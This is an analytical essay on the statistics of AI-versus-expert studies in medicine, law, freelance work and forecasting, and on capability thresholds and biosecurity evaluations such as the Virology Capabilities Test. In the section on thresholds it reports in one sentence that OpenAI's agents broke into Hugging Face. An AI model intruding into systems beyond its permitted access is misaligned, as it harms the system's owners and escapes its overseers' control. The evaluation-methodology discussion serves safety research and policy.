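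In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again in a follow-up they had not preregistered. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI's remaining lead was 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The AI's 1.9-point effect has a p-value of about 0.01, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests. When participants got a new £1 to keep or donate, those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to canvassers (−2.2 to 5.0).

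## From test scores to professional work

A study can have fair questions, enough experts and a plan published in advance, and still show only that the AI did better on a test. Getting from "the AI scored higher than doctors on these cases" to "the AI is better at a doctor's job" takes four more premises:

- The cases resemble the work.
- The score captures what matters to the patient or client.
- Somebody has counted the rare but severe errors.
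- The result holds when people use the AI at work.

According to IT之家, Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla reviewed hundreds of studies before drawing this kind of conclusion in the article mentioned earlier. Whether those studies can support the conclusion depends on what they tested.

### Do the cases resemble the work?

Most studies of language models in clinical medicine don't use data from real patients. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style questions and 1,857 used simulated scenarios. Only 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, and 19 of those (0.4% of the total) were prospective randomised trials. The language models outperformed people in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how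 realistic the task was and how well trained the people were.

At least a quarter of the studies had samples smaller than 30. If the AI and the expert disagree as often as in the invented test, a paired comparison on 30 cases can reliably detect only a lead of about 26 points or more.

Reviews of single specialties report similar findings. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* covers 31 studies, 5 of them prospective, and rates 24 at high risk of bias, mainly because they used invented cases or guideline questions instead of consecutive patients. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found that 24% of 187 studies used real patient data and 34% compared the model with ophthalmologists.

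The best argument for written cases is that many describe real patients. Brodeur and colleagues' emergency department experiment used unedited hospital records, and o1 still did well. A system that reasons well from a patient's record has a skill that doctors need every day.

But somebody else had already questioned the patient and decided what to write down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Nigeria in which a language model commented on the notes of community health workers, who have a three-year diploma. The model's advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms that a physician had recorded for the same patients. The improvement closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', so missing information was a handicap but not the main one.

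An AI can also question patients directly. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE system on 100 patients of a Boston clinic. Each patient had a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, which was taken from the patient's chart eight weeks later. Three evaluators who didn't know where each list came from found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists and those of the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners (p = 0.6).

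That comparison is hard to interpret. The clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, so their own lists weren't independent of it, but they could examine patients in person and AMIE couldn't. The study also excluded emergencies, mental health complaints, pregnant patients, people whose main language wasn't English and anyone who had only a phone to chat on. These are some of the patients with whom a text chat seems most likely to go wrong.

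Leaving out hard cases can also inflate an AI's results. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 461 online urgent care visits in which reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%. The study excluded cases in which the AI had low confidence, though a clinic would still have to treat those patients.

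### Does the score capture what matters?

Most medical scores reward the right diagnosis or a complete plan, and few deduct points for waste. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Xi (2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. In the AMIE study, the clinicians' treatment plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, although the evaluators found no significant difference in safety.

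The cost of the tests an AI orders varies between systems. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reported that Microsoft's system chose tests with lower estimated costs than the physicians did, at least in simulation. A reader who sees only the accuracy of two systems can't tell which one would triple the cost of testing.

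Researchers often handle such problems by asking experienced doctors to read the notes of a consultation and judge the care as a whole. This is reasonable, since an expert can weigh things that no scoring scheme lists. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of clinics in Kenya, used this method and reports that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent physicians. Patients' own reports of how they fared did not differ significantly.

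The Nigerian experiment tested the method itself. Twenty-one health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read the language model's comments and revised the plan. The clinics' physicians, who had examined and treated the same patients, then compared the two versions without knowing which was which. Three academic physicians did the same for some of the patients, using only the written notes.

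The academic physicians preferred the plans written with AI, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. Laboratory tests, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, gave mixed results. The AI led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary tract infections that came back negative, and detection of these conditions did not rise significantly. Abaluck and colleagues count 3.75 AI recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move the health worker's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them.

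If the study had relied only on the academic reviewers, it would have been another report that AI improves care. A language model is very good at making a note look complete, and a reader of the note can't see what the health worker failed to ask. The experiment was limited to two private clinics, and the physicians' own plans may sometimes have been wrong. It also tested AI as an aid to health workers, so it doesn't show that note reviews mislead as much when an AI competes with a doctor.

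### Severe errors that a test is too small to find

An average score can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors per 100 cases, one of them severe, while a doctor makes 15 errors per 100 cases but only one severe error per 500. If a severe error does 50 times as much harm as a minor one, the AI does 9 + 50 = 59 units of harm per 100 cases and the doctor does 14.8 + 10 = 24.8, so the AI does more than twice as much harm despite making fewer errors.

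A test of 100 cases may well miss this. If the AI's true rate of severe errors is 1%, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent cases is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%. To find the highest rate that zero errors in *n* cases leaves open, we look for the rate *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, the true rate of severe errors could be as high as about 3% even if none appear in 100 cases.

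| Cases without a severe error | Highest rate still compatible | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Less than 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

The AMIE study has this result. A physician watched every chat and had instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm, if the AI distressed the patient, or if the patient asked. Nobody stopped any of the 100 chats. The true rate of such stops could still be 3%, which would mean 1,200 stops if each of the clinic's roughly 40,000 patients had one chat. The lack of stops also doesn't mean the AI made no errors, because the supervisors corrected mistakes in a conversation with the patient afterwards.

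Doctors make severe errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. An AI can make severe errors and still be an improvement, as long as it makes fewer of them, or less harmful ones, than the people it would replace.

Finding out whether an AI makes severe errors more often than doctors takes a much larger study than showing that it does better on average. Suppose doctors make a severe error in 1 case in 1,000 and the AI makes one in 2 in 1,000. Researchers would need about 23,500 cases for each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer by choosing cases in which severe errors are likely, such as chest pain that might be a heart attack, but the result would then apply only to those cases.

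Supervision may catch some of the errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the patient's data. They usually noticed the hallucinations, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. The paper calls it premature to let such a system work alone.

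### Does the result hold when people use the AI?

The best-known trial of this premise is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4 in late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps.

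The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% and scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without it (95% interval 2 to 30). A physician who had copied GPT-4's answers would probably have scored far better than most of the physicians who could consult it.

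Most retellings make both results sound more precise than they are. Goh and colleagues ran GPT-4 three times on the same six cases, so its lead could be anything from trivial to enormous. The trial was designed to detect a benefit of 8 points from access to GPT-4, and the interval for the measured benefit extends to that same figure. Physicians therefore gained nothing close to 16 points, but access may still have helped them, although both the paper's discussion and Sánchez's review contain the claim that GPT-4 "did not improve" their reasoning.

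A later trial of 92 physicians, half of whom had access to GPT-4, did find a benefit. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with access scored 6.5 points higher than the others on five cases about managing treatment (2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. The two trials may have measured the same modest benefit, since their results differ by 4.5 points, with an interval of roughly −3 to 12. They therefore don't establish that GPT-4 helps with treatment but not with diagnosis.

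Poor prompting was an early explanation for the small gains. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* tested this explanation using the chat logs of 64 physicians from these two trials. Most pasted in the case or used the chatbot like a search engine, and no approach was associated with higher scores. With so few physicians per approach, the study could easily have missed a useful technique, but it found no evidence that a short course in prompting would have closed the gap.

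Pooling the trials doesn't settle much yet. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Two of them reported combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, with an average gain of 4.9 points (0.7 to 9.1). But the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably lie, ran from −32 to 41 points, so the pooled result is almost no help in predicting what would happen in another hospital.

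AI has helped more in narrow visual tasks. Sánchez cites a trial with 685 patients that tested software for marking suspicious spots during a colonoscopy. The software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But doctors who rely on such software may become worse at finding adenomas without it. In another study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. That study only compared the periods before and after, so something else may have caused the fall.

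Emanuel and Khosla argue for avoiding these problems by leaving the doctor out, and Goh's result seems to support them, since GPT-4 did best alone. There is direct evidence for one narrow task. Sánchez describes a prospective trial in 900 people with diabetes in which a program looked for eye damage without a specialist checking its work. It found 87.2% of the cases, correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, and met the targets set in advance. For general medical care, though, a physician watched every chat in the AMIE study, and the trials above left the decisions to people. A high score for AI alone on six written cases is a good reason to run a trial of AI alone, but it can't replace that trial.

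### Nine thousand patients in Kenya

The largest of these trials to use a language model took place in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. The model read what the officer typed into the patient's record and commented automatically. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

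Reviewers of 2,000 consultations rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans significantly better with AI, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high on each. But the AI did not clearly reduce treatment failures, which occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the AI's favour, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes no difference.

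The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which the uneven split of patients at some clinics could explain. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other, so if its patients were sicker than average, the raw rates would make the AI look worse than it was. Still, a benefit that appears only after adjustment and isn't statistically significant is weak evidence. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 prevented to one caused.

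The abstract says that AI assistance "was safe", but the discussion rightly says that the lack of a difference should not count as evidence of equal safety. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other died or went to hospital, an odds ratio of 0.77 with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. The data therefore fit both a large reduction in such events and almost a doubling. The researchers say that detecting modest differences would take more than 100,000 patients.

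The officers also didn't always follow the advice. In 1,000 consultations where the AI raised its most serious alert, experts rated 92% of its advice safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts judged 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. So even good advice may have had limited influence on patients' care. A test of GPT-4o on written cases would not have revealed that.

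The researchers didn't set a non-inferiority margin beforehand. If they had chosen, say, 20%, an upper limit of 1.08 would have been enough to show non-inferiority, but a margin chosen after the results were known would prove little.

### A margin set in advance: the MASAI trial

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, software decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists still read every image, so the trial compares AI-supported reading with ordinary reading. It can't show whether AI alone reads mammograms better than radiologists.

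Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the trial's main result for about 106,000 women. The outcome was interval cancer, which is breast cancer that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The protocol allowed the rate with AI to be at most 20% higher than without it. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval is below the 20% limit, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

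AI-supported screening stayed within the study's limit by a small margin. The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872 women, so the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers. Two more cancers in the AI group would have moved the upper end of the confidence interval to about 1.21, past the limit of 1.20. Although the study included about 106,000 women, the precision of its main result depends on the number of cancers, which was only about 175.

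Non-inferiority is useful here because the AI saved work. Sánchez reports that the number of screen readings fell by 44%, while screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared. The main doubt is that some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

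MASAI satisfies the four premises better than any other study here, at least for screening in Sweden. Its cases came from actual screening, and it measured what happened to patients rather than opinions about a note. The outcome it measured was a rare and serious error, and radiologists used the AI in their normal jobs. Public and charitable funds paid for the study. But news reports can easily overstate its results. *AI Is Already Beating Human Doctors in Medical Tests* (2026), in the magazine Reason, correctly describes the screening as "AI-assisted" but cites it alongside results that fit the headline.

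### Lawyers

Nothing comparable to MASAI supports the claims about lawyers. In the Stanford study described above, graders preferred the AI's answers to law professors' answers in 75% of blind pairings. The graders were the same professors who had written the human answers, and they had no reference answer to grade against.

The study's nearly 3,000 pairings make the result look more precise than it is. If they were independent, the 95% interval for the AI's win rate would be about 73% to 77%. But they come from only 40 questions and 16 professors. If the win rate varied with a standard deviation of 20 points between questions and 15 points between professors, the standard error would be about 5 points and the interval about 65% to 85%. That is still far above 50%, so the AI very probably writes answers that law professors prefer.

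The inference to legal work is weaker. Expert preference is a sensible measure of an explanation, and explaining the law is part of lawyers' and professors' work. But a client who wants a contract reviewed mostly needs to know that nothing dangerous is left in it. A reviewer who misses one clause that lets the other side walk away has failed, however well the rest of the review reads. The test format can matter too. In the Indian legal exams, the AI lost its lead on the written papers, which are closer to a lawyer's work.

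Even a perfect score doesn't rule out rare errors. Descrybe reported that its own legal AI answered all 200 bar exam questions correctly, but by the rule of three, the true error rate on such questions could still be 1.5%. Because Descrybe sells the system, an independent repetition would be more useful than another 200 questions. Martínez has reanalyzed GPT-4's bar exam result in detail, but no independent reanalysis of the Stanford or Descrybe results appears to have been published.

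### Paid projects, and how fast a negative result dates

Another approach is to replace the test with work that somebody has paid for. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as the one a human professional had delivered. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5%.

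On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same table. With 240 projects, the interval for Claude Fable 5.2 is about 35% to 48%, so chance doesn't explain its lead over those two models or the rise since 2025.

The index meets the first premise well, because its cases are real jobs, and it comes closer than most tests to scoring what a client cares about. It still doesn't show that AI outperforms freelancers, since the professional's work was better on 59% of the projects. It also doesn't report failures that would do damage separately from those that would merely disappoint a client. Clients who can tell good work from bad might reasonably try the AI first and hire a person if the result is poor, but other clients need a much higher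 success rate.

By late 2026, the 2.5% figure was 13 months old and badly out of date as evidence that AI can't do freelance work. Clinical trials take at least that long to run and publish. Goh's trial was published ten months after its last session. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and reported its main result in 2026.

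Findings about people probably last longer than findings about models. A better model doesn't help if clinical officers ignore its advice, and someone reading a note still can't learn what the health worker never asked about. A good result for one model doesn't automatically apply to the next, which may be better on average and still make a severe error that the old one didn't. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 cases without such an error to show that these errors occur in fewer than 1 case in 1,000.

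## What capability forecasts and policy thresholds need

How much evidence is enough depends on the decision, and in particular on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Demanding thousands of cases before an AI replaces doctors is reasonable because the doctors can keep working in the meantime. That may be too much to demand when testing whether an AI could help someone build a weapon, since people may already be using the model by the time testing ends.

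### When to act on uncertain evidence

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or other action. There are two ways to get the decision wrong. A false alarm means acting although the model is below the threshold, and a miss means doing nothing although the model is above it. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, then

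expected cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

expected cost of not acting = *p* × cost of a miss

Acting is the better choice when the second cost is larger than the first. Solving for *p* gives the rule:

act if *p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the decision-maker should act when *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%.

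| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

As the first row shows, waiting for 95% certainty makes sense only if a false alarm is about 20 times as bad as a miss.

The 5% in this rule means something different from the 5% in a significance test. A significance test assumes that the model lacks the capability, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims otherwise.

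Suppose a policy requires safeguards if the AI in the invented test is truly more than 10 points better than the expert. Its measured lead was 6 points with a standard error of 5.1, so no significance test would show that it had crossed that threshold. But if every true lead seemed equally plausible before the test, there is about a 21% chance that the true lead exceeds 10 points. Someone who considers omitting needed safeguards 20 times as bad as adding unneeded ones should add them whenever that chance is above 4.8%, and so should add them here.

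The 21% probability depends on prior beliefs. If similar AIs had mostly matched the expert, with true leads that varied around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the probability would be only about 2%, which is too low to justify acting under the same rule. People can reasonably disagree about these prior beliefs and about the costs. Scientific journals have good reason to use significance tests, which require neither.

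The loss from a false alarm also depends on the action taken. Suppose a miss causes a loss of 20, unnecessary monitoring a loss of 1, and an unnecessary delay to a release a loss of 10. If either measure would prevent the harm, monitoring is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above about 5%, and delay only when it is above 33%. A developer can therefore start with a less disruptive safeguard while it gathers the evidence needed to justify a more disruptive one.

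### Projected dates for parity with superforecasters

Safeguards take time to build, so decision-makers also want to know when an AI will reach a given level. The Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly projected when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench. It fits a straight line to the scores of the best models over time and extends the line until it meets the superforecasters' score.

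| Projection published | Gap at the time | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.020 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | 0.017 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026, Brier score | 0.017 | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026, Brier Index | 2.7 index points | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

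In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity, ten months before the most recent projected date. All four intervals include July 2026, but each is about two years wide, so this was a weak test of the method. The gap was the same in January and March, yet the projected date moved back by four months. The institute cautioned in March that it had fitted the lines to only a few models, and that its intervals did not cover the possibility of progress becoming nonlinear.

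Error in the human baseline adds to the uncertainty about when AI will match superforecasters. In October the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the best AI scores were improving by 0.016 Brier points a year. At that rate, an error of 0.001 in the superforecasters' score moves the parity date by about 23 days. The standard error of their score on market questions, 0.0086 by the figures in *The Copier Line*, contributes 0.0043 to the standard error of their overall score. That moves the parity date by about three months, which gives a 95% range of about six months in each direction. If the published intervals cover only uncertainty in the fitted line, adding this error would widen the 23-month interval from March (on the Brier score) to about 26 months. Error in the score on dataset questions would widen it a little more.

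The choice of trend line can matter far more. *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, a post from mid-2025, fitted lines to the three models that had each set a new record on ForecastBench. The line reached the superforecasters' level in December 2028 when it was based on all questions, including unresolved ones scored against crowd forecasts, and in May 2034 when it was based only on resolved questions. The post warned that projections from three points would "surely be wildly off".

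The same post described a trend based on computing power instead of release dates. The benchmark's creators had estimated that models would match superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ training operations. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, had used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, and the largest training runs were growing 4.9-fold a year. At that pace, a model would have reached parity by about May 2025. The three projections used the same benchmark but spanned nine years. The post's own guess was instead mid-2026, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2030. That guess was closer to the date of the institute's announcement than any of the three projections.

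Projections can also seem inconsistent with each other. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute projected parity on market questions for March 2026 and on dataset questions for June 2026, but overall parity only for November 2026. This is probably because overall parity requires one system to do well on both types, and different models led on each, GPT-4.5 on market questions and o3 on dataset questions. By January, the institute had moved its projected date for market questions from March to August.

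The date also depends on what counts as parity.

| Definition of parity | First reported |
|---|---|
| Not significantly worse than Metaculus's team of professionals | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's preliminary ranking, which uses only dataset questions | By March 2026 |
| Equal to superforecasters on dataset questions, according to the institute | May 2026 |
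| Above the superforecaster median on market questions | June 2026 |
| Not significantly worse than superforecasters overall, according to the institute | July 2026 |
| Average score at least equal to that of Metaculus's professionals | Not by summer 2026 |
| Equivalent to either group within a narrow margin | Not by early December 2026 |

The first two did not last. The Metaculus bots lost the next contest by almost 18 points. Good Judgment points out that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on the preliminary ranking in March, but only one was still above it in mid-April, after more questions had resolved. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute counted 17 entries above the superforecaster median. A threshold that requires AI to pass the human benchmark only once will sometimes be triggered by a lucky result, while one that requires proof of equivalence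 may trigger years late.

For policy, the early end of an interval often matters more than the central date. Suppose parity with superforecasters were a capability that required safeguards, and a miss did 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. Safeguards would then be justified once the probability of parity passed 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If the early half of the October 2025 interval follows a bell curve, that happens in early February 2026, nine months before the projected date. If the safeguards took six months to build, work on them should have begun in August 2025, two months before the institute published the projection. Waiting for the leaderboard to show parity would have delayed the work further, because the institute lists a new model only 50 days after its first forecasts.

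### Thresholds in company frameworks and in law

Some capability thresholds don't depend on how a model compares with human experts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

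Other thresholds do refer to professionals. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework set its "High" level for AI self-improvement at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But people at the same level vary in ability, and neither company specified whether the model had to match the average one or the best.

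California's 2025 law on frontier AI also relies on a comparison with experts. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their own thresholds, but lets them choose which experts to use and how many. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists human uplift studies, which compare people working with and without an AI, among the methods developers can use. The code also calls for a safety margin in case developers' tests underestimate a model.

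None of these four texts specifies how likely it must be that a model has crossed a threshold before the developer has to act. The developer therefore makes the most important choice in the decision rule, though a regulator or court could later disagree.

### Showing a capability and ruling it out

A framework can require action once someone shows that a model has a capability, which puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is dangerous. Or it can require action until someone rules the capability out, which puts the burden on those who want to release the model without extra safeguards, usually the developer.

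Anthropic took the second approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for weapons. The company had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. OpenAI also acted before it was sure about Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, and the break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents. OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical two weeks later, after further evaluations.

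Ruling out a capability usually takes more evidence than showing it. If a model breaks into several well-protected systems in a fair test, it can do so. If it fails all 30 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, by the rule of three. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes about 300 failures in a row. Even that rate would be dangerous, since an attacker who can try 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

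Small tests are also the main reason the burden of proof matters so much. Suppose safeguards are required if a model outperforms experts. One model is truly 10 points better than the experts and another is 10 points worse, and both models' results vary from question to question as much as in the invented test. The table shows how often each rule gives the wrong answer with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

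| Questions | Better model escapes safeguards, if the test must show that a model is better | Worse model gets safeguards, if the test must show that a model is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71% | 71% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 4% | 4% |

The two rules are equally unreliable with few questions, but their mistakes do different amounts of harm. Suppose a given model has a 10% chance of being the better one, and a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. With 30 questions, the expected harm per model is equivalent to about 1.4 false alarms under the rule that requires proof of capability, and about 0.65 under the rule that requires proof of its absence. Adding safeguards to every model without testing would be equivalent to 0.9, so it is better than using a small test under the first rule.

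The first rule also rewards developers for weak testing, because a capable model is much more likely to show "no significant advantage over experts" on 30 questions than on 300. Under the second rule, a developer with a harmless model has an incentive to test it on more questions.

A model can also look safe because the testers did not bring out its full abilities. Cassi AI's forecasting system compares its forecast with the market price and reconsiders if they differ a lot. The institute reports that this step improved the score by almost 0.01 Brier points, which is equal to about seven months of AI progress at 0.016 points a year. A test without this step would have made the system seem about seven months further from matching superforecasters than it was. The effect may be just as large for dangerous capabilities, and users will keep finding such improvements after a model is released.

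Some of the newest tests are very small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a test in which OpenAI's model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Using unpublished results is an excellent way to avoid contamination, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory. But if the model and experts disagreed as often as in the invented test, a paired comparison on 21 cases could reliably detect only a lead of about 31 points or more. Finding no lead would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the model is safe.

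### The Virology Capabilities Test

The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is one of the best-known comparisons between AI and experts on a dangerous subject. It measures how well people and models solve practical problems in virology laboratories. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop it, and many questions came from niche problems in their own experiments.

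SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test of 322 questions, 221 of them with an image, that remained after review, editing and trials with non-experts. Each virologist answered a set of questions matched to his or her declared expertise. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* adds that the virologists had internet access and that o3 outperformed 94% of them on the questions within their own specialties.

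Matching questions to specialties avoids the bias in studies that test experts outside their field, which makes o3's lead more impressive. But people who overrate their own expertise will still receive questions that are too hard for them. The trials with non-experts may also have lowered the virologists' scores by removing questions that most people in the field could answer.

o3 leads by almost 22 points, and its score on the 322 questions has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the gap between the averages is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions. But the averages cover different questions, because o3 answered all of them and each virologist answered only some. The 94% figure avoids this problem by comparing o3 with the virologists on the same questions.

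How precise the 94% is depends on how many virologists took the test, which need not be the 57 who helped to develop it.

| Virologists o3 outperformed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 17 | 94% | 71% to 100% |
| 34 of 36 | 94% | 81% to 99% |
| 50 of 53 | 94% | 84% to 99% |

Even a sample of 53 virologists is too small to distinguish an AI that beats five experts in six from one that beats nearly all of them. These intervals also assume that the virologists were a random sample of their profession, which volunteers rarely are. The result supports the claim that o3 did better than most virologists like those sampled on questions like those tested, but not the more precise claim that only one virologist in 17 is better.

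Short question sets add an error that favours the experts. Suppose each virologist answered 15 questions, every virologist's true accuracy was 22%, and o3's was 44%. If their right and wrong answers were independent, o3 would outscore a given virologist about 86% of the time, tie 7% and lose 7%. An AI that was better than every expert could easily appear to beat only nine in ten. The true share of these virologists that o3 can beat may well be higher than 94%.

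The ratio of two scores is less reliable than either score. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* found that o3 scored twice as high as the virologists on the text-only questions, but that ratio depends on how strict the scoring is. If each question has five parts and all of them must be right, someone who gets 74% of the parts right will score about 22%, and someone who gets 85% right will score about 44%, so an 11-point advantage on the parts doubles the score.

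Developers still use the test, though not always the same version. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the AI model Beam on the text-only questions, and warns against treating them as results for the whole test. It counts 279 questions in the full test, of which 172 require images and 107 are text-only. SecureBio counted 322 questions, of which 101 were text-only. Beam therefore took a different version from the 2025 virologists, so their average is only a rough guide to how experts would do on Beam's version.

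A high score is good evidence of expert-level knowledge, though the Beam report notes that the test measures risk-relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out a misuse from start to finish. A low score is much weaker evidence of safety, because the test compares the model with experts, while the threshold is about helping amateurs. Suppose an amateur with internet access would score 5% and a model scores 15%. The model is worse than the virologists but could still help the amateur a great deal. Ruling that out would take a study that compares amateurs with and without the model.

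### Precaution and its costs

The case for acting on weak evidence is strongest when missing a dangerous capability would cause irreversible harm, such as the release of a pathogen. A developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard after a few months. Evidence also tends to come late, as the parity projections show, so a policy that requires statistical significance will usually take effect after models already have the capability.

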